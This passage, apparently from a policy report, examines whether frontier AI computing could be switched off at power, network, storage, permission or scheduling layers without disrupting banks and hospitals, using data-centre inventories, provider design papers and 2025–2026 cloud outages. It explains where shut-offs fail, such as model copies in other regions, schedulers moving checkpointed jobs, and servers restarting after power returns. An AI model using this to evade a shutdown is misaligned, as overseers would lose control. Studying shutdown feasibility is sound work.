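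That 13% is a minimum. Many of the other 93 sites are probably dedicated too, since the inventory focuses on data centres that opened in 2024 or later in order to find those optimised for AI. But this focus also biases the sample. Older cloud buildings with a few halls of accelerators are less likely to be included, and more likely to hold a bank's servers as well. Dedicated sites therefore probably make up a larger share of the inventory than of the world's AI computing.

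Some sites in the inventory look shared. Globaia (2026), which republishes the data, includes a QTS building in Atlanta where xAI has about 12,400 GPUs and occupies only part of the space. The other tenants are not listed, so someone cutting power to the building would not know what else would stop. The cluster is small by current standards, at 17 MW compared with 1,246 MW for Colossus 2. Globaia's copy also includes a 47 MW Microsoft site with no named user in San Antonio, where Microsoft runs an ordinary Azure region. Epoch AI names no user for a 77 MW Google site at Arcola in northern Virginia, where Google also has an ordinary region. Neither record shows that ordinary cloud servers share the buildings. In a recent version of the database, 25 of the 96 sites had no named user.

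The method is currently weakest at Amazon, the largest cloud provider, because the cooling model does not work on its standard data centre, which has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI says one of these data centres can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, so an ordinary-looking AWS building might contain a large AI cluster, a bank's database, or both. The researchers expect the design to become less practical as racks draw more power.

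AI and ordinary data centres in separate buildings can also stand close together. Meta's Prometheus site in New Albany, Ohio, combines tents, rented space and the company's traditional data-centre buildings, according to notes quoted in beSpacific's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. In April 2026 the inventory's researchers, who study these sites full time, removed five of Meta's "production" data centres from the site's total after an industry expert told them that these were not the ones converted for AI. While looking for Prometheus, they also found AWS and Microsoft sites in the same business park. Cutting power to one building might leave its neighbours running, but cutting it further up the grid might shut them down too.

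### Where the models answer requests

The case for separation is strongest for training, because inference needs far fewer chips for each copy of a model and a provider can spread copies across locations. Knowing where a machine is also reveals little about who depends on it, since, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes, people can use many of the systems remotely through cloud services.

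AWS sells Anthropic's Claude models to businesses through Bedrock (Fortune, 2026), and customers reach Bedrock through ordinary cloud regions. In 2025, Bedrock's routing option for the United States could send a request for Claude Sonnet 4, then one of Anthropic's leading models, to northern Virginia, Ohio or Oregon. Companies also keep websites and databases in all three regions.

Microsoft and Google offered similar options that year. A business renting an OpenAI model from Microsoft could keep its requests in one Azure region, let them move within a larger zone such as the EU, or let Microsoft send them anywhere in the world where it hosted the model. Google rented out its Gemini models through its Vertex AI platform, where customers could pick a region or use a global address that didn't let them choose where the model ran. Not every model was available under every option, and the models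 have changed since.

A cut to one region would therefore affect customers differently depending on how their requests are routed. The model would still run in other regions, so a shop whose chatbot uses global routing might notice only a delay. A bank would lose access to the model if it had told the provider to keep its requests in the affected region, perhaps because the law restricts where customer data can go. The most closely regulated users may thus have the least protection against a regional shut-off.

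AWS publishes which regions offer a model, but not which of a region's buildings run it. These records show that switching off the whole Ohio region would stop AI and ordinary business systems together. They are little help in determining whether AI could be switched off alone within the region, because AWS could keep all its Bedrock accelerators there in halls, or even whole buildings, that contain no customer databases and could be switched off separately.

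### Interchangeable capacity

Leaving accelerators idle is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networks. A company that can run any job on any free chip wastes less of that money than one that reserves each site for a single purpose.

Anthropic has built software that decides which workloads run on which chips across rival clouds. It can choose among Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on the company's filing for its stock-market listing. Anthropic says this lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier. The same flexibility would help its models keep running if one site were shut off, whether or not anyone intended that.

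In the same filing, Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might put their own computing needs ahead of Anthropic's. This suggests that they could use at least some of the same chips, or the space and power for them, for their own AI products, since otherwise the risk would not be serious. It does not imply that they could use the chips for any workload. Accelerators are interchangeable with other accelerators, but a bank's account database runs on general-purpose processors, and putting those in halls built for very dense racks would waste costly power and cooling equipment. Providers therefore have a much stronger reason to house different companies' AI together than to house AI with banking systems.

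Data centers are also only partly interchangeable. New Carlisle has the computing power of about 818,000 H100 chips and Colossus 1 about 276,000, so even an idle Colossus 1 could take on only about a third of New Carlisle's work. Anthropic could make room by delaying training or limiting how much customers use its models, and would presumably protect the most valuable uses first. A very large training run would be harder to continue, because its developer could resume it only on another cluster that was big enough.

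Cutting the power to a dedicated campus is therefore an effective way to stop training, and it would spare banks and hospitals, except any that use a model running there. It is a poor way to stop a finished model, because copies would keep running in ordinary cloud regions. Stopping those copies would mean cutting power to buildings that might also hold other companies' servers. Blocking the model in software avoids that problem, provided that every company hosting a copy cooperates.

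The balance may shift toward separate sites. Anthropic has begun leasing data centres under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, with $125.2 billion of rent payments over five years, and expects them to make up a growing share of its spending on computing. Its partners will find the land and power and run the buildings. Forlini reports that the aim is to depend less on suppliers who are also competitors. The plan could also mean that more of Anthropic's computing runs in buildings that don't also host banks' systems. However, more sites would give the company more places to move a model after a cut.

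### Oracle's hospitals and OpenAI's chips

Oracle is the best test case for whether essential services and frontier AI share a site, because it sells hospital record systems and owns the chips that OpenAI uses at Abilene. It has at least two more sites under way for OpenAI. One is 20 km from Abilene, with 1,400 MW planned, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. The other would have 1,750 MW and run on fuel cells, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. OpenAI is the only user listed for each of the three sites.

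Abilene is unlikely to be a centre for hospital records as well. Oracle entered that business in 2022 by buying Cerner, an established American records company, and the first building at Abilene was not fully working until September 2025. The hospitals that Oracle hosted before then were all on machines elsewhere. Oracle could have moved some of them since, but only by putting them in buildings that it says it has delivered to another customer. It would also have had little reason to, since a record system needs reliable backup more than it needs accelerators.

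None of this rules out frontier AI sharing buildings with essential services. Oracle's ordinary cloud regions also rent out accelerators, and hospital records could be in the same buildings. Tenants can also change. Epoch AI mentions in its survey of the Stargate sites that OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene, which leaves room for a different tenant next to OpenAI. No public dataset lists the tenants of each building, for Oracle or for any other large provider. Customers who ask where their data is usually learn only the region, and the arrangements between AI developers and their hosts are often secret.

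On the available evidence, cutting power at Abilene would stop a large part of OpenAI's computing but would probably not stop any hospital's records system. Switching off one of Oracle's ordinary regions could stop both hospital records systems and AI, and switching off all of Oracle certainly would.

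## Design documents on what AI and other services share

Site records rarely show how a provider has wired a building or what software runs it, but the providers' engineers have described both in customer manuals and research papers. These documents help to answer whether an engineer could stop an AI model and leave a bank's payment software running, at each layer the two may share, from the power supply up to the software that assigns work to machines. They describe what the engineers intended, and real outages sometimes go differently. Several of the papers date from 2015 to 2022, so they are better evidence of what providers know how to do than of how any particular building works today.

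### Power supply

Electricity reaches a data centre from a utility substation, and transformers and distribution units carry it to rows of racks. If the utility supply fails, batteries keep the servers on while diesel generators start. An engineer can cut the power at any of these stages, and a cut closer to the racks shuts down fewer servers.

*Data Center Power Oversubscription with a Medium Voltage Power Plane* (Sakalkar, Kontorinis and colleagues, 2020) describes a power supply design that Google had installed at several campuses. In Google's older design, each distribution unit served 2–3 MW of equipment and had its own backup generator. The newer "power plane" serves tens of megawatts from one pool of generators. Because servers rarely all peak together, the larger pool let Google connect at least 25% more equipment than the supply could carry if everything peaked at once. Google could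 also put general servers, storage and accelerators wherever the floor had space. In such a building, AI and a bank's software could share all the power equipment from the substation down to the row.

Each row has its own breaker. If the generators become overloaded, automatic controls disconnect whole rows in an order engineers have set in advance. Google could use the same breakers to shut off AI alone, provided it kept accelerators in separate rows. Disconnecting a mixed row would also stop the bank's servers.

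Google first tries to reduce the load in software and disconnects rows only as a last resort. Meters report the power draw every second. When the draw reaches 98% of the limit, a control program suspends low-priority tasks on tens of thousands of machines, and power falls within about four seconds. Accelerators can keep calculating for several seconds after the program that sends them work has paused, so Google kills that program rather than pausing it, which stops the chips sooner but loses any unsaved work.

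Microsoft developed a way to cut power rack by rack. *Flex*, by Zhang, Kumbhare and colleagues, describes server rooms with four battery-backed power supplies. If one fails, the other three immediately take on its load. In the worst case, each then carries 133% of its rating, which it can do for only 10 seconds, so software has to shed the excess within that time. The software can switch off racks whose service also runs in another zone (13% of the workload simulated in the paper) and slow down many of the others (56%), but it leaves the rest alone (31%).

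Cutting power to selected racks within seconds is therefore an established technique. An order to stop AI would mostly require a new label for the racks that hold accelerators. Without that label, the software might leave the AI running. Zhang and colleagues noted that GPUs might lack the power controls that ordinary processors had, so the software would have left a rack of such GPUs untouched if its service had no copy elsewhere. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the company and its partners have developed GPUs that enforce their own power limits, which has narrowed this gap.

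Systems that reduce power according to priority are also widespread. By June 2023, Microsoft had deployed one on millions of servers across all its data centres. *nvPAX* (2026), a paper on dividing power among a data centre's users, lists others at Google and Facebook. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) reports trials on AI clusters in which priority labels still determine which jobs slow down or wait.

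Backup power affects which servers would stop if the grid supply were cut. Microsoft chose the Atlanta site of Fairwater for its reliable grid supply and gave the GPUs there no backup generators, battery-backed supplies or second power feed, so they would stop almost at once if the grid supply stopped. In a shared building where only the general servers, such as a bank's, had backup, cutting the grid supply would stop the AI while those servers ran on generators until the fuel ran out. If everything had backup, the same cut would stop nothing until someone also shut down the generators.

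### Zones for accelerators

Google has gone further and put some accelerators in different cities from its general servers. Google Cloud's *AI Zones* lists an AI zone in Austin, Texas, that belongs to the Dallas region, and another in Lincoln, Nebraska, that belongs to the Council Bluffs, Iowa, region. Cutting power to the Austin site would leave the servers in Dallas running.

Google also discourages customers from putting other work in these zones. It limits the creation of machines without accelerators there, and its Kubernetes service, which places customers' software on machines, uses an AI zone only if the customer asks for one. A bank is therefore unlikely to put its database in the Austin zone by accident.

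Each AI zone has a "parent" among the region's ordinary zones, with which it shares a software update schedule and sometimes infrastructure. Google Cloud warns that a fault in the parent could also affect the AI zone, so customers shouldn't use the two as backups for each other. A bad update could plausibly affect both, but a deliberate power cut at the AI zone in Austin has no obvious way of spreading to its parent in Dallas. Google lists only two AI zones and also rents out accelerators in ordinary ones, so the separation is still limited.

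### Cooling

Cutting off cooling is a poor way to shut off AI, because an air-cooling unit cools whatever stands near it and servers without cooling take time to overheat. When cooling fails, operators reduce the heat by choosing which work to stop. Microsoft's archived post *Designing and managing servers for cloud scale datacenters* explains that if an air-cooling unit fails, the company keeps public-facing services at full performance and slows or temporarily stops internal processing.

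Liquid cooling allows a more selective shutdown. At Fairwater, liquid circulates in a closed loop through metal plates on the chips, which lets Microsoft run racks of about 140 kW. If a building cooled its accelerators with liquid and its general servers with air, stopping the liquid would force only the accelerators to shut down. But it could damage expensive chips, and opening a breaker would achieve the same result more safely. If the liquid loop and the air units passed their heat to the same chillers, turning off the chillers would also affect the bank.

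### Building network

Large AI clusters have a network that ordinary servers don't need. At Fairwater, very fast links join the 72 GPUs in each rack, and a "backend" network joins the racks into one cluster. Each GPU connects to the backend network at 800 gigabits per second. An engineer can disable ports on the backend switches with routine commands, which would halt a training job spread over many racks without affecting the bank's traffic.

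Shutting off the backend network might not stop inference, because a model that fits in one rack can answer requests without it. The engineer would also have to block the connections that carry users' requests. Network rules can block individual machines, so this step could also leave the bank connected, but turning off the building's main switches would disconnect everyone.

Microsoft has built a long-distance network only for AI, which links its Fairwater sites with older AI supercomputers. Cutting it would stop a training job from running across several sites, but each site could keep running its own work.

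### Storage

Accelerators can be far from general servers and still depend on the same storage. Google Cloud's *AI zones*, a guide for storage customers, recommends keeping the master copies of training data and checkpoints (saved states of a model) in the region's ordinary zones. A cache in the AI zone holds copies of the files that the accelerators use most. The systems that store the master copies may also store a bank's records, so turning them off could stop both the AI work and the bank's services.

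An administrator can instead withdraw the AI job's permission to read its files, which leaves the bank's files accessible, but this takes effect slowly. A model that is answering requests is already in the accelerators' memory and would keep answering until something restarted it. A training job could continue until it needed a file it hadn't already loaded or tried to save its progress.

Cutting power to an AI zone stops the accelerators at once, but the checkpoints remain in the ordinary zones, so the developer can resume training wherever it finds enough available chips.

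### Permissions and static stability

Permissions offer a precise way to block AI without disrupting a bank at the same provider. A company with many AWS accounts can use AWS Organizations to attach a rule that forbids calls to AI models and leaves everything else alone. Google Cloud's *Manage AI zone visibility* describes a similar tool that can bar a customer from creating anything in an AI zone. Another Google setting hides AI zones from menus but doesn't block their use.

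These rules control requests. A customer that rents accelerators and runs its own model on them doesn't need permission for each calculation, so the model would keep running after the customer lost its permissions. Stopping the model requires a command to stop or delete the machine, which goes through the control plane.

The control plane may not be working in an emergency. A rented server then keeps running on its last instructions and can start again after a reboot, a property called static stability. To make this possible, AWS avoids circular dependencies, in which two services each need the other to recover.

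This protects the bank but also makes an AI model harder to stop. A brief power cut might not stop it, because an AI server could restart automatically when the power returned.

IAM and the domain name service are among the few services that AWS calls global. Each of these services has its control plane in a single region. The table lists the main ones.

| Global service | Purpose | Location of control plane | What should continue if the control plane fails |
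|---|---|---|---|
| IAM | Permissions | Northern Virginia | Logins and permission checks for existing users |
| Organizations | Rules for groups of accounts | Northern Virginia | Enforcement of existing rules |
| Route 53 | Domain names | Northern Virginia | Name lookups and health checks |
| CloudFront | Delivery of web content from nearby sites | Northern Virginia | Delivery that customers have already set up |
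| Global Accelerator | Routing of users' traffic | Oregon | Existing routes |
| Network Manager | Management of private networks across regions | Oregon | The networks themselves |

Some operations in regional services also depend on northern Virginia. AWS's storage service keeps files in "buckets". AWS's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1* says that creating or deleting a bucket in any region requires a check in northern Virginia, because no two buckets may have the same name. According to AWS, changing who may read a bucket also depends on northern Virginia. An engineer in Frankfurt might therefore be unable to block access to a model's files that way during a failure in Virginia.

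Cutting off the whole northern Virginia region would therefore do harm that cutting off another region would not. For example, customers in other regions could not create the load balancers and many of the databases they might need to take over work from Virginia. The paper that lists these dependencies dates from 2022, and AWS has since reduced at least one. Software used to send many requests for temporary login credentials to northern Virginia by default. AWS now handles those requests in the region where they originate, if that region is enabled by default.

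AWS advises customers to prepare for a control-plane failure by creating an emergency administrator in advance, with all its permissions already attached, and locking the password in a vault. A company could prepare an AI shut-off in the same way. It could set a standing rule that only sessions with a certain tag may use AI models, and have its own login system add the tag. To shut off the AI, it would have the login system stop adding the tag. New sessions would then have no access to the models, and existing sessions would lose it when they expired. Nobody would have to make a change through the control plane in Virginia.

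### Name lookup

Software usually finds a service by looking up its name, so removing an AI service's name makes it unreachable for most new users. A domain administrator can remove that name without removing a bank's. Some software could still reach the AI service because it stores addresses it has already looked up. Training would probably continue too, since the machines involved don't need a public name to connect to each other.

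On AWS, removing a name requires the Route 53 control plane, but customers can redirect users without it if they have set up AWS's on/off controls in advance. These controls change the result of a health check, and Route 53 then sends users to a different address. The controls run in five regions, and AWS advises customers to keep the controls' addresses at hand in case they can't look them up during an emergency. AWS designed the controls to move traffic out of a failing region, but a customer could also use them to redirect its chatbot's users to a notice that the AI is off.

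### Job scheduling

A scheduler is the software that decides which job runs on which machine. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes one that manages groups of machines called cells, typically with about 10,000 machines each. Every job has a priority, and the priority bands, from highest to lowest, are monitoring, production, batch and best effort.

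Borg works through waiting jobs from the highest priority down. For each task, it looks for machines with enough room, and counts space that lower-priority tasks are using as available. If it needs that space, it pre-empts (kills) those tasks, starting with the lowest priority, and puts them back in the queue. Production tasks cannot pre-empt each other, because one pre-emption could set off a chain of others.

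Priorities let Google run different kinds of work on the same machines. In shared cells, 98% of machines ran production and lower-priority tasks together. Verma and colleagues estimated that separating the two would require 20–30% more machines in a typical cell. Borg also runs Google's main storage systems and the virtual machines that Google rents to cloud customers. Cutting the power to one of these machines could therefore stop several unrelated services.

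An administrator with the right privileges can delete any job in a Borg cell, which is the most precise way to shut off AI at any layer. It can stop an AI job and leave a bank's software running on the same machine. But the administrator needs to know which jobs to delete, and Borg's central controller has to be working. If the controller fails, running tasks continue, much as rented servers on AWS do.

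Trying to isolate an AI model by disconnecting its machine from the controller could result in two running copies of the model. Borg treats the disconnected machine as failed and restarts its tasks elsewhere, even though the originals may still be running. It removes the duplicates only when the connection returns.

By 2019 Google had added to Borg a middle priority tier between batch and production, and a separate scheduler that held batch jobs back until a cell had room (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020, *Borg*). Best-effort batch work had grown to about a fifth of a cell's capacity. *Thunderbolt* (Li, Wang and colleagues) describes a Google system for reducing power on servers that run both batch work and services that need quick answers.

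These priorities reflect how much an interruption would matter, not whether a job is AI. A chatbot that people are using would probably rank as production, while a bank's overnight report might rank as batch, so Borg would stop the report first in a shortage. A scheduler could instead select every job that uses an accelerator, but that would include a bank's fraud-detection model and miss small AI models on ordinary processors.

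Microsoft's AI scheduler avoids part of this problem because it runs only AI jobs, not services such as banks' databases. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it treats hundreds of thousands of accelerators around the world as a single cluster. The scheduler can pause a job, shrink it onto fewer chips or move it to another region. To do this, it intercepts the commands between a job and its accelerators, waits until all parts of the job reach a consistent point, and saves the contents of their memory. The job then resumes where it stopped, usually after tens of seconds, without repeating any work.

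Singularity ranks training jobs by how close they are guaranteed to run to their speed on dedicated chips. Premium jobs get at least 95% of that speed and Standard jobs 70%, while Basic jobs get whatever capacity is left. Shukla and colleagues call these percentages illustrative. When demand for a finished model rises, the scheduler moves chips from training to serving that model. In an emergency, this default would cut training to keep inference running.

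A scheduler like this would make an AI shut-off less disruptive, because a false alarm would set the developer back only by the length of the pause. But it also makes a local shut-off less effective. A job that has saved its state can move to another continent and resume, so the order to stop has to reach the scheduler for the whole fleet.

Microsoft now describes Fairwater as part of an "elastic system" that allocates AI work across sites. Google Cloud customers can give its Kubernetes service a ranked list of hardware, for example TPUs in an AI zone first, then other machines. If the list includes accelerators outside that zone, shutting off the zone could cause the service to start replacements on them, unless an administrator changes the list first.

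### An illustrative region with three zones

An invented region can illustrate the harm from a less precise cut. It has three zones, each with one building and 100 MW of general servers. Zone A also has 60 MW of accelerators, and zone B has 40 MW. A bank runs its software across all three zones, with enough servers in each to carry half its peak load.

| What someone cuts | AI removed | General servers removed | Bank's remaining capacity |
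|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator clusters in A and B | 100 MW | None | 150% of peak |
| Building A | 60 MW | 100 MW | 100% of peak |
| Buildings A and B | 100 MW | 200 MW | 50% of peak |
| Whole region | 100 MW | 300 MW | None in this region |

Cutting the two accelerator clusters removes as much AI as cutting the whole region and leaves every general server on. Cutting building A removes 60% of the AI, and the bank can still serve all its customers. Cutting building B as well removes the other 40% but leaves the bank with half its peak capacity. That might be enough at night, when fewer people make payments.

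The bank has 50% more servers than it needs at peak, as AWS advises for surviving the loss of one zone. To keep full service after losing two, it would need enough servers in each zone to handle its whole peak, or three times its peak need in total. Few customers are likely to pay for that, so cutting off two buildings would affect even many customers that had followed AWS's advice.

The example leaves out several complications. The first is that **AI jobs also need general servers**. Some of the servers in the 300 MW would prepare data for the accelerators or handle users' requests, so shutting off general servers could stop AI as well. Shutting off only the accelerators would leave those servers with little to do, but any programs that an AI agent had already started on general servers would keep running.

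**Shared storage** could make the cut to zones A and B much worse for the bank. Many databases keep copies in three zones and save a change only when two of the copies confirm it. With only zone C left, such a database could not record new payments, so the bank's servers there would be of little use. AWS says it designs its regional storage to recover from the loss of one zone and gives IAM enough spare capacity in each region to survive the same loss. Neither commitment covers the loss of two zones.

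**Traffic would also surge into zone C**. Suppose the general servers in all three zones are two-thirds busy, as the bank's are at its peak. Buildings A and B hold 133 MW of work, and C has 33 MW to spare, enough for a quarter of it. Customers who had planned to start new servers after a failure would all ask for them at once. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* warns that starting servers after a failure is less effective when the failure is large, because it relies on the software that launches servers and on free capacity in the surviving zones. The bank would keep the servers it already had in C, but a hospital that had all its servers in A might find none left to rent.

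## Outages that show which services fail together

Outages test whether a cloud handles failures as designed, because nobody chooses what breaks or prepares the other services for it. If a bank's online services and an AI model go down at the same time, they may depend on the same component, and the provider's incident report can often identify it.

The table compares five outages between October 2025 and November 2026. None was a deliberate shut-off of AI, so the last column gives only the nearest equivalent.

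| Outage | Cause | Duration | Essential services hit | AI services hit | Nearest shut-off level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, northern Virginia, October 2025 | Software deleted a database's address | 14½ hours | UK banks and tax authority | Perplexity | Region, but mostly its control plane |
| AWS, UAE and Bahrain, March 2026 | Drone strikes | Months | Banks and payment firms | Not disclosed | Several buildings, later a region |
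| AWS, northern Virginia, May 2026 | Cooling failure | About 7 hours at the worst-hit customer | Financial exchanges | None reported | Part of a building |
| Google Cloud, London, October 2026 | Cable fault, then generators failed to start | About 6 hours | Banks, courts, hospitals and post | Speech recognition and chatbot tools | Building |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Software bug | About 24 hours | Courts, hospitals, pharmacies and shipping | Copilot, plus some functions of ChatGPT and Claude | Whole provider, but one family of products |

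### An empty address record in northern Virginia

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how two automated programs deleted every address for DynamoDB in the region on 19 October 2025. DynamoDB is a database service that AWS rents to customers and also uses to run many of its other services. Software finds DynamoDB by looking up its address in the domain name system (DNS). The addresses change constantly as AWS adds and repairs equipment, so the two programs keep them up to date. The Planner writes lists of current addresses, and three copies of the Enactor publish them.

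1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the published one, then ran into unusual delays.
2. Another Enactor published a much newer list and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, published its old list over the new one.
4. The other Enactor deleted that old list because of its age, and all the addresses went with it.

This left the record in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand. AWS runs the three Enactors in separate availability zones, which protects them from a fire or a power cut but not from a fault in how they work together.

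The addresses vanished at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, which was 7:48 the next morning in Britain. Engineers restored them by 2:25 a.m., but the outage continued until 2:20 p.m. because other systems had failed in the meantime.

Server launches failed because AWS's management software keeps a "lease" on each physical server and renews it every few minutes with a check that uses DynamoDB. Without DynamoDB, the leases gradually expired. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that the renewals timed out and had to be retried. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the software, which had renewed every lease by 5:28 a.m. A backlog of network settings then left many new servers without working connections until 10:36 a.m.

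Load balancing failed because automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived. When a check failed, the software took working equipment out of service, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This left some customers without enough capacity for their traffic. Engineers turned off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

InfoQ (2025) reports that the outage affected most AWS services in the region. In Britain it hit banks and the tax authority, HMRC, during working hours, even though AWS has a region in London. These organisations may have run some of their software in Virginia or bought a service from a company that did. Perplexity, an AI search engine, also went down, and its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, blamed AWS.

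Some failures also affected AWS regions outside Virginia. Some customers couldn't log in to the management website for those regions. For about an hour and a half, customers in every region who used IAM credentials couldn't run queries on Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service. AWS had designed IAM to work independently in each region, but a defect made Redshift look up users' groups in Virginia.

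Rented servers that were already running stayed healthy throughout, as static stability requires. But for several hours, while banks were already losing service, an operator might have been unable to switch off an AI server with ordinary commands. Once a physical server's lease had expired, AWS had to renew it before it could stop or otherwise change the rented servers on that machine.

### Software faults that spread worldwide

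Dividing a cloud into regions gives less protection against a software fault if the provider installs the same software in every region. In June 2025, a Google Cloud outage also took down customers such as Spotify and Discord. IT Pro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* traces the outage to a new feature that Google had added to a policy-check system without properly testing it. If such a system fails, it can block requests to both AI models and databases, even if the machines running them are working.

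Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 began in servers that direct traffic for Microsoft 365, its package of email, Teams chat and video, and other office software. An update released from July onward contained a bug but ran worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble, according to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026). At about 8 p.m. New York time on 11 November, Microsoft's systems automatically moved Teams traffic onto the servers that handle Outlook email. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) reports that an unrelated problem had already reduced those servers' capacity and that the extra traffic triggered the bug.

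Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna attributed the failures to "lock contention" (Kelly, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage*), in which many parts of a program wait for something that only one of them can use at a time. This may explain why the bug did more damage on newer machines, whose processors have more cores and so can have more tasks waiting at once. Microsoft's tests had focused on less powerful machines.

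Microsoft's automatic recovery then made the problem worse by moving traffic from failed servers to others that seemed healthy, where the bug appeared too. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that safeguards meant to contain the trouble within a region also failed. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Restarted servers failed again under the traffic waiting for them. Engineers also tried undoing recent updates, which had no effect because the bug was months old.

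Microsoft took about 15 hours to realise that the scattered server failures were part of a larger problem, and another 15 to start installing a fix. An emergency shut-off could run into similar delays if engineers first had to work out which component was causing the danger.

Essential organisations use many of the services that failed. Deutscher (2026), in *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide*, reports that US courts delayed cases and that Britain's National Pharmacy Association warned of slower prescriptions. The outage also affected hospitals and public transport agencies. The shipping company Maersk and the stock exchange operator Euronext told customers about communications problems, which are much less serious than ships or trading stopping. Organisations that ran Microsoft's email software on their own machines kept their email.

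Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, includes OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected, but the reported AI failures were narrow. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours*, reports that both companies had trouble with their Microsoft 365 connectors, which let ChatGPT and Claude read a user's email and documents. Anthropic warned in a status notice, copied in outages.live's *Anthropic* (2026), that requests to mail, calendars and Teams chat might fail, but it did not report that Claude itself had stopped. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, also failed, partly because some of its features need data from users' inboxes.

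Two services can therefore fail together even though only one depends on the other. Claude needed Microsoft's email servers to read somebody's email, but the servers could deliver email without Claude, so switching off Claude would not have taken them down. A list of everything that failed at once is only a starting point for predicting the harm from an AI shut-off, because investigators need to know which services depend on AI.

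### Drone strikes in the Gulf

Iranian drones struck AWS sites in the Gulf in early March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. They directly hit two buildings in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged equipment at a third building in Bahrain, according to AWS notices copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*.

While fighting a fire at one of the UAE buildings, the fire department cut off both the power supply and the generators. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* quotes an AWS notice that the company was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on. A public authority had therefore shut off a whole cloud building and controlled when it could restart, and it had no reason to distinguish between the customers inside.

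Drone strikes badly impaired two of AWS's three availability zones in the UAE. The third kept running, although some of its services were affected indirectly. Customers had trouble with rented servers, storage and databases, as well as AWS's management website and command-line tools, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Customers would use that website and those tools to move their work elsewhere or shut it down.

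IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reports disruptions at several large banks: Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and contact centre went down, Emirates NBD had delays in phone and WhatsApp banking, and First Abu Dhabi Bank had intermittent trouble online. The payment companies Alaan and Hubpay also had outages, as did Careem, a taxi and food delivery app.

Most of these bank outages affected the ways customers reach their bank. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank told people to visit a branch for urgent transactions, which suggests its staff could still use its account records. Branches were little help to workers who rely on their phones to receive wages and send money home.

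AWS urged customers to move to other regions. To do this, a customer could copy whatever data was still accessible or restore a backup kept elsewhere, then start new servers and direct users to them. Some firms recovered quickly. Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* reports that Careem was fully operational by Tuesday, 3 March, two days after the first strikes. Hubpay also restored its core functions. These recoveries show that a company can survive losing buildings in one region if it has usable data and somewhere else to run its software, but they don't show that either firm could have survived losing AWS as a whole.

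It is unknown whether Iran's strikes on AWS data centers in Bahrain and the UAE affected AI. The US military uses AWS for some of its work, including running Anthropic's Claude, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the military did not disclose whether the attacks affected its operations. The military may have been running Claude from AWS data centers in other countries, in which case the strikes would have disrupted banks without stopping the model.

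### A power cut in London

Google's London region also has three zones. On 20 October 2026 one of them, europe-west2-b, lost power, and Google Cloud (2026) published a report on what followed. The building normally has two feeds from the electricity grid, with diesel generators as backup. Engineers had disconnected one feed for repairs, and at 6:53 a.m. an underground cable fault cut the other.

The generators should have started, but the controller only checked whether either feed had voltage, not whether it was connected to the building. The disconnected feed still had voltage on the network's side of its open breaker, so the controller sent no start signal. The batteries ran out within minutes, and the servers lost power at 7 a.m. Staff switched to a standby supply, and the data halls had power again by 8:20.

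Power was off for about 80 minutes, but the main disruption lasted just over six hours. The storage devices had stopped without warning and had to recover before Google could safely restore customers' access. According to Haranas, the outage affected banks, courts, hospitals and thousands of businesses, including Royal Mail, Revolut, HSBC and Lloyds Bank.

The region's two other zones never lost power, yet some customers there also had trouble. Software and databases that had been running in the failed zone tried to restart in the other two, which didn't have enough free capacity. Parts of the region's control plane also kept calling components in the failed zone and waiting for replies. During the outage, customers could not create, update or delete some regional resources. An attempt to remove an AI service by deleting its resources might therefore have failed.

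Customers who had prepared for the loss of a zone had mixed results:

- **Bigtable**, a database service, switched customers with copies in several zones to a working copy, as Google had intended.
- **Cloud SQL**, another database service, switched some customers at once. Others had to wait because the storage system hadn't correctly recognised that the zone had failed.
- **Apigee**, which manages connections between companies' software, should have had one copy of its data in each zone. A scheduling error had put two of the three copies in the zone that failed. The remaining copy could not form a majority, and customers had errors for over seven hours.

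A hospital could therefore have paid for protection against this kind of failure and still lost service because of a mistake by Google. To find out whether a hospital could survive a building's shut-off, regulators would need to test its systems, because the design alone would not have revealed Apigee's error.

Google's list of affected products includes Speech-to-Text and Dialogflow CX, a tool for building chatbots. An earlier version of the report also mentioned Vertex AI Prediction, which runs AI models for customers, but the final list omits it. Google found no effects outside the London region, so its Gemini models could have kept answering requests elsewhere while British hospitals were without some of their systems. Cutting power to a building like this would do a lot of harm and reduce AI only slightly.

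### A cooling failure in northern Virginia

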